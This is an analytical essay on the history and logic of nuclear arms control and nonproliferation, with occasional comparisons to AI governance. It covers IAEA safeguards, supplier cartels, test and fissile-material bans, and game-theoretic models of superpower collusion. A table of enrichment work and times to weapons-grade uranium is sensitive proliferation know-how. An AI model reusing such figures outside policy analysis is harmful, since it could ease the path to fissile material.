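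In May 1997 the agency's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol. Its main purpose, according to an IAEA paper, is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state that accepts the protocol also has to report on its uranium mines, certain nuclear waste, and industrial work such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually at a day's notice, and take samples that may carry traces of secret work. The IAEA draws its "broader conclusion", that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only for states with a protocol in force.

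The protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide is the least likely to adopt it. Robichaud counted 140 states with a protocol in force in 2023.

### The trigger list and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Iraq had also exploited a gap in the export rules. *Supplier controls* are export rules shared by the states that sell the materials and equipment needed to cross the threshold. Article III.2 covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce weapons-usable and other enriched material, but the treaty does not define the phrase. Supplier controls began when fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it meant.

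Members of the Zangger Committee also wanted "fair commercial competition", according to the committee's own history in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026). Sellers that insisted on safeguards did not want to lose contracts to sellers that didn't. The committee therefore drew up the *trigger list*, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The committee has no legal authority, and each of its 39 members applies the list through its own export laws. The committee has kept adding detail to the list, including a section on gas centrifuges in 1984 and a much longer one on enrichment in 1994.

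India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, a few months before the list came out. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and India had separated it with the help of American technology. In response, seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975. France had not joined the NPT and so was not on the Zangger Committee. The seven became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published guidelines in 1978 that called for particular caution in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

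The NSG was "not active" between 1978 and 1991, according to its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019). It revived because NPT members called for tighter rules and news then emerged that Iraq had bought industrial goods that were not on any nuclear list and used them to build items that were listed.

In 1992 the group adopted a second list, for *dual-use* goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. It had some 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. If one member refuses to sell such an item, the others must consult it before they approve a similar sale. Dual-use lists are the closest nuclear equivalent of export rules on AI chips, which are also sold mostly to ordinary customers.

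The NSG also made *full-scope safeguards* a condition of supply in 1992. Until then, a member could sell a reactor to a country that accepted inspection of that reactor alone, even if the country had another one that nobody inspected. The new condition requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it can buy anything on the trigger list. The NSG uses the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, so the condition excluded India, Israel and Pakistan. In 2004 the group added a "catch-all" rule, which lets governments control goods on neither list if the buyer may want them for a weapons programme.

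Four years later the members made an exception for India. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, accept safeguards on the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on testing. In return, members may sell it nuclear goods for its safeguarded civilian plants. India got most of the benefits of NPT membership without joining or giving up any weapons, and imported fuel can leave more of its own uranium for making them. The group has turned down both India and Pakistan for membership because they are outside the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

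### Why sellers have to act together

One strict exporter achieves little if the buyer can go to another. Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, bases a theory of proliferation on this problem. Suppliers compete for market share, and buyers, a few of whom want a bomb, play them off against each other for lower prices, better equipment and, above all, looser conditions on its use. The great powers act as "thwarters" and try to organise the suppliers into a cartel with common rules. Its members can still compete to sell reactors, but they must not sell enrichment or reprocessing plants, because a buyer without either cannot turn uranium or spent fuel into bomb material.

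India could choose among competing nuclear suppliers. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer. They also used France's interest to get a better reactor design from Britain. India refused international safeguards on the facilities it imported, made separate arrangements with each seller, and was producing plutonium by 1964.

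South Korea started later and was less successful. In 1969 the Nixon administration told its allies to do more for their own defence, and President Park Chung-hee began to seek at least the option of building a bomb. South Korea asked Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. US intelligence thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. But by then the suppliers were coordinating. The United States persuaded France to agree to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold to South Korea. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless the French deal was cancelled. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

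Gheorghe finds the same pattern in the overall numbers. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974 (roughly one every four years), two from 1975 to 1990 (one every eight years), and one from 1991 to 2014 (one in 24 years).

Ten cases is a small sample, and the early ones include the United States and the Soviet Union, which no export rule could have stopped. The word "cartel" also overstates how tightly the NSG is coordinated. Gheorghe writes that a single objection blocks a sale, but according to the group's own history, it does not take collective decisions on export licences. The group was also dormant for most of the second period. Much of the pressure on South Korea came from an ally it depended on for defence.

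The mechanism is more convincing than the label. A buyer with fewer sellers to choose from has less bargaining power, whether or not the sellers hold regular meetings. The exceptions also fit, since North Korea and Iran both got enrichment technology from Pakistan, a seller outside the group. Gheorghe also predicted that growing rivalry among the United States, Russia and China would weaken the NSG and lead to a sharp rise in proliferation. No state has built its first bomb since then, so there is not yet evidence for that part of the theory.

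### Did the controls keep the number down?

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that 15 to 25 countries might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Robichaud describes a secret study that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had sent Kennedy a month earlier. It named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them by then. India tested a device the following year, and South Africa built its bombs later. The other four never built any. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

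The treaty and the export rules may not explain all of the difference, because many forecasters of the time assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted building one once it had the physical ability. Robichaud estimates that two dozen countries now keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge. If so, Kennedy was roughly right about how many countries could build a bomb but overestimated how many would want to.

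It is harder to determine why so few states wanted to build nuclear weapons. Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it, and that several pressures pushed them toward that decision.

Security guarantees reduced the need for a bomb. The United States promised to defend allies that went without one, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. This is a good explanation of why Germany and Japan did not build nuclear weapons, but a poor one for neutral Sweden.

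Sanctions and force made it riskier to seek a bomb. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Sanctions have a mixed record against governments already determined to build a bomb, but that record may understate their effect because it omits governments that never started a programme for fear of sanctions.

Robichaud thinks norms may have mattered most. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a treaty that keeps their region free of nuclear weapons, which reassured each of them about its neighbours. But a state that does not want a bomb loses nothing by signing, so the many signatures may be as much a result of low demand as a cause of it. Some signatures also meant very little. Romania had signed the NPT, but its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, privately dismissed the treaty in 1975, saying "if we decide to produce them, we will produce them".

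These explanations are compatible with the controls having an effect, because they mostly concern how many governments want a bomb, while inspections and export rules affect how many of those governments succeed. In South Korea, the government's interest in a bomb grew when the American guarantee began to look less reliable, and suppliers then blocked the purchases. The delay allowed time for the politics to change, and Chun Doo-hwan, who became president in 1980, had ended the effort by 1981. Romania bought French equipment for handling spent fuel and extracted a small amount of plutonium in 1985, but it could not expand the work without foreign help. It turned to a purely civilian programme after Ceaușescu fell in 1989.

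Most likely, few states wanted nuclear weapons enough to pursue them, and the controls stopped or delayed several of those that did. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite the controls. The same controls probably would not have held back twenty governments as determined as those two.

### Latency: close to a bomb and within the rules

*Latency* is the ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly without having built one. The NPT permits much of it. Article II forbids a state to manufacture a weapon, but Article IV protects its right to peaceful nuclear energy, which many governments take to include enrichment and reprocessing under safeguards. This overlap was known when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. An IAEA document from that year described peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of material for weapons (in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation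 Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026).

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). The table gives the work needed to make 28 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium, which contains one significant quantity, and the time a small plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would take.

| Starting material | Amount needed | Work remaining | Time |
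|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7 per cent) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| Reactor fuel (5 per cent) | 580 kg | 1,200 SWU | 3 months |
| 20 per cent enriched | 130 kg | 430 SWU | 1 month |

These figures are idealised. They assume that the waste from enriching natural uranium still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and that operators strip the richer material only down to the natural level. They leave out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and make the weapon.

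More than three-quarters of the enrichment work is done by the time the uranium is fit for an ordinary reactor, because most of the uranium-238 is removed at the beginning, leaving far less material to process in each later step. The plant in the table is also very small by commercial standards. A large power reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes of new fuel a year, and enriching all of it to 5 per cent would require a plant with a capacity of about 144,000 SWU a year. In principle, such a plant could produce a bomb's worth of HEU from natural uranium in two weeks.

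Inspectors would probably notice if a declared plant started making highly enriched uranium, but other governments might have only weeks to respond. A state could also stay within the rules while it built up a stock of reactor fuel, then give notice of withdrawal under Article X. The notice period is three months, about as long as the small plant would need to turn that fuel into material for a first bomb.

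Since the treaty does not close this gap, exporters have tried to narrow it. NSG members limit their sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Gheorghe describes American agreements that require reactor buyers to give up both technologies. Russia has offered to build, own and run power stations abroad, supplying the fuel and handling the waste. These arrangements cannot take enrichment away from countries that already have it, such as Japan and Brazil, and they last only as long as buyers accept them. The United Arab Emirates agreed to the American terms but announced in 2015, after the nuclear deal with Iran, that it no longer felt bound by them. Saudi Arabia has insisted on keeping the option to enrich. In 2018 its crown prince said that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

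## Why one regime cannot do the other's work

The pressure that kept South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant did not remove a single warhead from the American or Soviet arsenals. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads did not make it any harder for North Korea to enrich uranium. The argument for treating these as separate jobs has four steps:

1. One nuclear weapon can cause a catastrophe, however many the leading states own.
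2. A ceiling on large arsenals removes none of the inputs to a first bomb.
3. A ban on first bombs does not limit arsenals that already exist.
4. Each danger therefore needs its own instrument.

### Testing the argument

Some scholars doubt that a new nuclear state is so dangerous. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, lists several works on the merits of letting nuclear weapons spread, including a 1995 debate between the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious, because the damage a war would do is so obvious, and that a slow spread might make wars rarer. Sagan replied that the weapons are controlled by military organisations, which have accidents, stick to routines that may not suit a crisis, and sometimes favour attacking a rival before the rival is ready.

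The separation argument depends only on how much damage the bomb can do. Waltz and Sagan disagreed about how likely a new owner is to use it, but Waltz also relied on the claim about damage, since a small arsenal deters nobody unless it can destroy cities. Missile defences are a better objection. A shield that could not stop a Russian attack might stop a single North Korean missile, so the harm a small arsenal can do depends partly on its target. But few countries have such defences, and a bomb can also arrive by ship or lorry.

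A state's first bomb can also create a new rivalry. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and a tenth state would add nine more. Most of these pairs are not enemies, but India and Pakistan are. A newcomer may therefore cross the danger threshold and start an arms race at the same time.

The claim about inputs is the best supported. To build its first bomb, a country needs fissile material, equipment, a design, engineers and a government that wants one. The SALT and START ceilings did not restrict any of the physical inputs. When Russia or the United States took a warhead off a missile to comply with New START, it could store the warhead with the plutonium still inside. A ceiling might still reduce demand by making other governments less eager for a bomb, but that would depend on how they reacted to it.

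The record also suggests that the size of existing arsenals and the spread of weapons to new states can change independently. While few new states were getting the bomb, the superpowers kept building, and Robichaud notes in Asterisk that they were still targeting each other with 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. They made their deepest cuts in the 1990s, but those cuts did not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Two episodes cannot rule out a delayed connection between the two problems.

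The NPT comes closest to contradicting the third step. Its members promise in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament, and many of them saw this promise as part of what they got in return for their own restraint. According to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law (2009), the non-nuclear states expected the five nuclear states to negotiate away their arsenals over the long term, so that the treaty would treat everyone equally. But Article VI sets no numerical limit or deadline, and the world's warhead total did not peak until 1986, sixteen years after the treaty entered into force.

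The conclusion is the weakest step. The premises show that a ceiling and a ban cannot replace each other, but they do not rule out a single instrument that does both jobs. A treaty that set the limit at zero for every state would do both, because the two problems would then be the same. Baruch's plan would have been one such instrument. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is another, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

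Arms control and nonproliferation become separate tasks once some states insist on keeping their nuclear weapons. A limit high enough for those states to accept would not stop other states from building arsenals. If all 191 members of the NPT had New START's allowance of 1,550 deployed warheads, they could lawfully deploy about 296,000, some 24 times as many warheads as exist today. So there have to be two standards, although one treaty could contain both.

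### The two regimes compared

| | Arms control | Nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | 191 states in the NPT, plus smaller groups of suppliers |
| Object limited | Launchers, missiles, bombers, deployed warheads and missile defences | Possession of any nuclear weapon, and access to the material and equipment for one |
| Duties | Equal or nearly equal | Unequal: five states may keep their weapons, the others may have none |
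| Standard | Relative: each side's ceiling makes sense only beside the other's | Absolute: no bomb, whatever others have |
| Verification | Each side monitors the other, with satellites and sometimes inspectors | An international agency accounts for nuclear material |
| Enforcement | The other side can respond in kind or leave | The IAEA reports to the UN Security Council; suppliers refuse sales |
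| Duration | Mostly fixed terms of 5 to 15 years | Indefinite since 1995 |

The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* calls the treaties limiting arsenals "vertical nonproliferation" and treats them as one branch of a single effort. But it describes different diplomatic channels and oversight for each branch, so its disagreement with the two-regime view is mostly about labels. Cases that fit neither regime challenge that view more.

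### The Lisbon Protocol

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left strategic warheads in three new countries besides Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* gives estimates of 1,900 in Ukraine, 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 100 in Belarus, plus at least 3,000 shorter-range weapons across the three. The United States had signed START I with the Soviet Union five months earlier, so it needed successor states to carry out the Soviet obligations, and it also faced the possibility of three new nuclear states.

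The five governments dealt with both problems in separate articles of a protocol they signed in Lisbon on 23 May 1992 (U.S. State Department, *START Treaty Lisbon Protocol*). Under Article I, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine jointly took on the Soviet Union's duties under START I. Under Article V, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time". Article VI made the protocol an integral part of START I, so the promise to give up nuclear weapons became part of a treaty about the size of arsenals.

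Article I would not have been enough, because the four successors could have met START I's limit of 6,000 warheads between them and each kept a share. Ukraine's parliament tried something close to this in November 1993, when it ratified on the condition that Ukraine would dismantle only 36 per cent of its delivery vehicles and 42 per cent of its warheads. START I required the Soviet side to cut its warheads by about 40 per cent, from roughly 10,000 to 6,000, so Ukraine was offering approximately its proportional share. It would have kept about 1,100 strategic warheads, nearly as many as China, France and Britain together have in their stockpiles today.

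That offer was fair by the standard of arms control but unacceptable by the standard of the NPT, and Washington and Moscow rejected it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in return for money for dismantlement, reactor fuel made from the uranium in its warheads, and security assurances that Russia later violated by seizing Crimea and invading. Ukraine probably could not have used the weapons, since its government never gained operational control of them.

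The parties could use each treaty as leverage to secure the other. In November 1992 Russia's parliament refused to complete ratification of START I until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all joined the NPT. Ukraine joined on 5 December 1994, and START I entered into force the same day. *Nuclear Disarmament, WMD Non-proliferation and Export Control*, from Belarus's Foreign Ministry, still describes the country's accession to the two treaties as "inseparably linked". The last warheads left Belarus in November 1996.

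Nuclear weapons may now return to Belarus. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia is building the infrastructure to deploy them there and has already sent its new Oreshnik missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. If Russia keeps control of any warheads it deploys there, it can argue that Belarus is still a non-nuclear-weapon state, as the United States does about the NATO allies that host American nuclear bombs.

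### The test ban

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) forbids every party from carrying out any nuclear explosion. This combination of equal and absolute duties appears in neither column of the table. Its preamble describes an end to testing as a measure of both disarmament and nonproliferation. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* explains that a ban would constrain new bomb-makers and also make it harder for existing nuclear powers to improve their weapons, though the treaty does not prohibit new or better designs.

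A test ban does little to stop a state from building its first bomb. The United States used the Hiroshima design without a full test, and South Africa and Israel built their weapons without acknowledging one. A ban also would not limit the size of an arsenal, because a state can keep producing a design it has already tested. Its main effect is to make it hard for a country with only simple fission weapons to develop a modern arsenal, because a compact two-stage warhead is difficult to get right without a test explosion.

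A test ban therefore affects states differently even when it binds them all to the same duties. Daryl Kimball's *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) counts more than 2,000 past nuclear explosions, over half of them American. A state with data from more than 1,000 tests loses far less from a ban than one with data from a handful. According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, India raised a related objection in 1996, that the nuclear-weapon states had not committed to eliminate their arsenals by any date. It also objected to the treaty's entry-into-force rule, which gave each of 44 named countries a veto.

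That rule has kept the treaty out of force for thirty years. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that a 179th state had recently ratified it. Nine of the 44 still have not. Seven of those nine have nuclear weapons, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A worldwide network of monitoring stations already operates, but inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. The United States alleges that China carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020, but Kimball says the available seismic data are inconclusive. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to such alleged tests.

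### The fissile material cut-off

A second proposal would ban all states from producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. Non-nuclear members of the NPT are already bound by such a ban. According to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, the new duties would fall mainly on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. Under a draft by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the IAEA would check compliance. The cut-off would thus apply the methods of nonproliferation to states that already have arsenals.

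A ban on producing new fissile material for weapons would limit existing nuclear arsenals very unevenly. Russia and the United States together have about 1,155 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Not all of it is available for weapons, but even a tenth, at 90 per cent enrichment, would contain some 4,100 of the IAEA's significant quantities, so a ban would hardly affect what they could build. North Korea has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, according to SIPRI figures reported by DW. If it obeyed the ban, it would be limited to about 90 warheads, unless it learned to use less material in each.

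Pakistan has blocked negotiations because it wants the treaty to cover existing stocks as well as future production, mainly because India's stocks are larger. In 2013 it told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, that a ban on future production would "lock in the advantage of those with the larger stockpiles". In 2024 it was still arguing that such a treaty would perpetuate asymmetries, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. The forum works by consensus, so a single member can block negotiations. In 1995 its members agreed on a mandate that left the question of existing stocks open and let any delegation raise it, but formal negotiations have never begun.

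Pakistan's objection is self-interested, but it is correct about the treaty's effect. Whether that effect is a fault depends on the treaty's purpose. If the aim is to prevent new bombs, it makes sense to stop production first and deal with old stocks later. But for a government comparing its arsenal with a neighbour's, a limit that freezes the difference is a bad one. The Vienna Group of Ten, a caucus of non-nuclear NPT members, calls the cut-off a quantitative control that complements the test ban. Together, the two would restrict the quantity and quality of weapons without capping either, but they would leave the largest arsenals mostly as they are.

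### China, recognised but never capped

The NPT recognises China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states, but no treaty has ever limited the number of their weapons. Britain set its own ceiling of 225 warheads and raised it to 260 in 2021 without needing any other country's agreement.

Russia and the United States still have 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads. The seven other nuclear-armed states have about 1,645 between them, and China's share is growing fastest. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Beijing's traditional position is that it will not negotiate until Washington and Moscow have made deep cuts. Xi Jinping did not repeat this condition before meeting Trump and Putin in November 2026, but the three leaders set no limits.

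A cut-off in fissile material production might restrain China more than its position suggests. An American representative told the Conference on Disarmament that China was the only one of the five without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, according to *Strat View 2026* (2026) from CISS, a Pakistani research centre. If China stopped production, its existing stock would eventually limit its arsenal. Chinese leaders could then see the cut-off as an arms control treaty that set a much lower limit for China than for the United States.

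### Four states that neither regime limits

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together have about 510 nuclear warheads. The first three never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties and describes its withdrawal as legally contested.

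India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan already have the nuclear weapons that nonproliferation was meant to keep them from acquiring. In principle, arms control should then apply to them, but no procedure exists for moving a country from one regime to the other. The omission is reasonable, because recognising each new nuclear state would reward it for building the weapons and might encourage the next. Still, no treaty limits the growth of these four countries' arsenals.

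Two-country ceilings work best when neither country has to worry about a third. India and Pakistan have 190 and 170 warheads, closer to equality than the United States and the Soviet Union were when they signed SALT I, which would help them agree on a shared ceiling. But India also has to consider China, which has more than three times as many warheads as India and has to consider the United States in turn. A ceiling of 190 would suit India and Pakistan as a pair but leave India permanently behind China. If India raised its limit to match China's, Pakistan would want to follow.

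### Which differences come from the Cold War

Only the parts of the division between arms control and nonproliferation that do not depend on Cold War politics could apply to AI. One such part is the difference between an absolute and a relative standard. As long as some states keep their weapons, no single number can serve as both a ban and a ceiling, and states' duties will be unequal. The Lisbon Protocol is the strongest evidence for this, because its parties had strong reasons to solve both problems at once and still needed two articles with two standards.

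Verification is divided between the two regimes partly by choice. Counting silos and measuring plutonium require different methods, but the IAEA could in principle do both. One obstacle is that inspectors from a non-nuclear state might learn how to build a warhead by examining one, and Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help non-nuclear states build them. Several international partnerships that include non-nuclear states are developing ways to verify disarmament. If they succeed, warhead inspections will no longer have to be limited to nuclear powers.

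The membership lists are much more a product of history. Arms control had two parties because two near-equals owned nearly all the weapons. The NPT's list of five nuclear-weapon states depends on its cut-off date, and a date a decade later would have added India. That date, rather than any fact about fission or deterrence, is why China's 620 warheads are lawful and India's 190 are an anomaly.

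## Why rivals cooperated against newcomers

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT while each was building missiles to aim at the other. Arming their allies would have been less surprising, and in the 1950s both did so to some extent. The Soviet Union helped China start its bomb programme, and the United States placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. By 1968 the two were jointly asking almost every other state not to acquire nuclear weapons.

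Scholars usually explain the treaty in one of two ways. In the "grand bargain" explanation, states without nuclear weapons gave up the option in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. In the "cartel" explanation, the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everyone else. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that each explanation depends on the other. The superpowers had to work together to coerce some states, which was feasible only because most states complied willingly. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense.

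H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, asked four scholars to review this theory and three related articles. Their reviews, introduced by Maddux (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, are mostly favourable but include some serious objections.

### What a patron loses when an ally gets the bomb

An ally with nuclear weapons strengthens its patron's side but depends less on the patron. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China tested one in 1964, after it had broken openly with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman think dealing with these "newly obstreperous" allies changed the minds of both superpowers, which until well into the 1960s had seen advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons.

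There is some evidence that a bomb makes an ally more independent. The political scientist Mark Bell found that Britain became more willing to act without American support in the Middle East after 1955, when it could first deliver nuclear weapons. But as Hal Brands notes in his review, Bell does not show that the weapons mattered in the decisions he studied. China is also a weak example, because its quarrel with Moscow began before it had a bomb.

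A nuclear-armed ally can also draw its patron into a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, lists occasions when the United States had to step in to prevent the threat or use of nuclear weapons, including the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the crises between India and Pakistan after 1998.

### Why neither would enforce alone

A simple calculation, which is not Coe and Vaynman's, shows why it might not have been enough for each superpower to restrain its own allies, even if it found their bombs troublesome.

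Suppose an ally's bomb gives its patron a military advantage *A* over the rival, and the rival loses the same amount. The patron also loses *B*, because the ally is harder to control. Stopping the ally costs *K* in pressure, security guarantees and resentment. A superpower that lets its ally go ahead ends up with *A − B*, and one that stops it ends up with *−K*. So:

*restraint pays for one superpower alone if B > A + K*

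If both let their allies go ahead, the two military advantages cancel out and each superpower loses *B*. If both stop their allies, each loses only *K*. So:

*joint restraint pays for both if B > K*

If *A* is 3 and *K* is 1, a superpower would restrain its allies unconditionally only if *B* were above 4. If *B* were between 1 and 4, both superpowers would gain from joint restraint, but each would be tempted to leave it to the other. On this reading, the trouble with France and China raised *B* into this middle range, where a deal was worthwhile and neither superpower would have restrained its allies without one.

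Joint restraint also made it less risky for a superpower to put pressure on an ally. The pressure could drive the ally towards the other side, unless the other side refused to help. Coe and Vaynman find that the superpowers generally refused. Both superpowers also pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty and responded to signs of suspicious nuclear activity.

By the 1970s, Washington's hardest arguments about nuclear exports were with its allies. Moscow was an early supporter of the suppliers' negotiations on their first common guidelines, while Henry Kissinger complained that the "Western European allies" had been "most troublesome". In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. American pressure slowed the work but did not make Bonn cancel the deal, and the sale was never fully carried out. Both episodes appear in an earlier H-Diplo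 discussion (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *Forum, No. 8*), in which Vaynman suggests that Washington accepted some damage to its alliance and its nonproliferation policy to keep both.

### Who joins, who needs a side deal and who stays out

Even two superpowers could not have coerced a hundred governments. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, most states would rather forgo nuclear weapons than live in a world where everyone has them, but only if their neighbours forgo them too. The superpowers provide that assurance by dealing with the few states that want a bomb regardless. Enforcement is feasible because most states comply willingly, and it gives them a reason to keep complying.

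Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, works out what it takes to bring different states in. His model starts with two neighbours in a local arms race. The intensity of their rivalry is *z*, and building a bomb costs *c*. Each neighbour's payoff depends on what the other does:

| | The rival goes without | The rival builds a bomb |
|---|---|---|
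| **The state goes without** | 0 | −*z* |
| **The state builds a bomb** | *z* − *c* | −*c* |

If *z* is larger than *c*, each neighbour does better by building, whatever the other does. Both then end up with −*c*, although both could have had zero. The nuclear powers can change this by offering a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threatening a penalty *d* for staying out. A state will join and comply, rather than refuse, if:

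*a + d ≥ z − c*

With *z* at 10 and *c* at 4, the reward and the penalty have to add up to at least 6. A state might also join and then cheat. Suppose inspectors miss a cheat with probability *q*, and a cheat who is caught loses the reward and suffers a penalty *s*. It follows from Verdier's set-up that honesty pays only if:

*a + s ≥ (z − c) ÷ (1 − q)*

If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the reward for complying and the penalty for cheating must now add up to 12. Better inspections therefore reduce the rewards and penalties that a treaty needs.

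A treaty that offers every state the same terms is easy to negotiate but requires large rewards, because the terms have to satisfy the most reluctant member. Suppose 80 states would join for a reward of 1, another 15 for 5, and the last five for 40. A uniform offer that brought in all 100 would require rewards totalling 4,000. A treaty worth 1 to each of the first 95, with a side deal worth 4 more to each of the 15, would require 155, plus the work of negotiating 15 deals. Adding the last five, even through side deals, would require another 200, more than all the others together. These invented numbers illustrate why Verdier expects three groups: states that join for the treaty alone, states that also need a side deal, and states left out because they would require too much.

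| Cost of giving up the bomb | What the superpowers used | Verdier's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The treaty's own terms | Sweden, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Morocco |
| Intermediate | The treaty plus security guarantees or specific threats | Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, Egypt |
| High | Exclusion, sometimes with sanctions | India, Israel, Pakistan; for decades also Argentina and Brazil |

Verdier also finds a statistical link between how burdensome compliance was for a state, the rewards and threats it received, and its decision to join. But the burden on one state can depend on a deal with another. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could build nuclear weapons quickly and easily. He said he had no wish to do so, but that this would depend on whether West Germany got them. Sweden would therefore join with few rewards or threats only if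 somebody else got West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons.

One weakness of Verdier's model is that it treats civilian nuclear technology as the treaty's main inducement. The historian Dane Swango found that the United States was already supplying such technology and did not make it conditional on membership. Vaynman, reviewing Swango's work, adds that the offer appealed mainly to states without a nuclear industry, which worried the United States least. The side deals probably did more to persuade the states of greater concern. Verdier also treats the nuclear powers as a single player, so the model does not address why rivals among them cooperated, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman set out to explain.

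Coe and Vaynman tested their own theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it. The reactions fit the theory's predictions, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. The disagreement may come partly from what each study counts. If most states comply because they expect others to be stopped, a study of only the states that were punished will miss most of the effect.

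Nuti, the most critical of the reviewers, disputes some of the evidence. Coe and Vaynman list Italy as an early supporter that needed only some diplomatic attention, but Nuti, who has written a history of Italy's nuclear policy, says it fought the treaty hard and gave in only in 1975. They also write that neither superpower interfered with the nuclear status of states in the other's bloc, but Gheorghe's research shows that the United States used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow. The first mistake makes compliance look more willing than it was, and the second makes collusion look more complete, though the two are not enough to overturn the data set.

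### Alliances and superiority as tools of nonproliferation

The historian Francis Gavin goes further than Coe and Vaynman. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was one of the main aims of American foreign policy after 1945, alongside containing communism and opening up the world economy. He uses "inhibition" to mean slowing, halting or reversing their spread, and limiting the consequences where that fails. The tools were legal (treaties and norms), coercive (sanctions and preventive attack) and reassuring (alliances and security guarantees). Gavin argues that the United States used them on friends and enemies alike to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action.

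This would explain why the United States kept seeking nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union, which it had little reason to do if a secure second strike was enough to deter an attack. But it had also promised to defend allies such as West Germany, and a president who used nuclear weapons on their behalf would put American cities at risk. Allies could more easily believe the promise if American forces could destroy much of the Soviet arsenal first. Gavin writes in the earlier forum that extending a nuclear umbrella required the patron to have more nuclear forces. His later essay *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that theories based on mutual vulnerability have failed to explain either American nuclear strategy or American nonproliferation policy.

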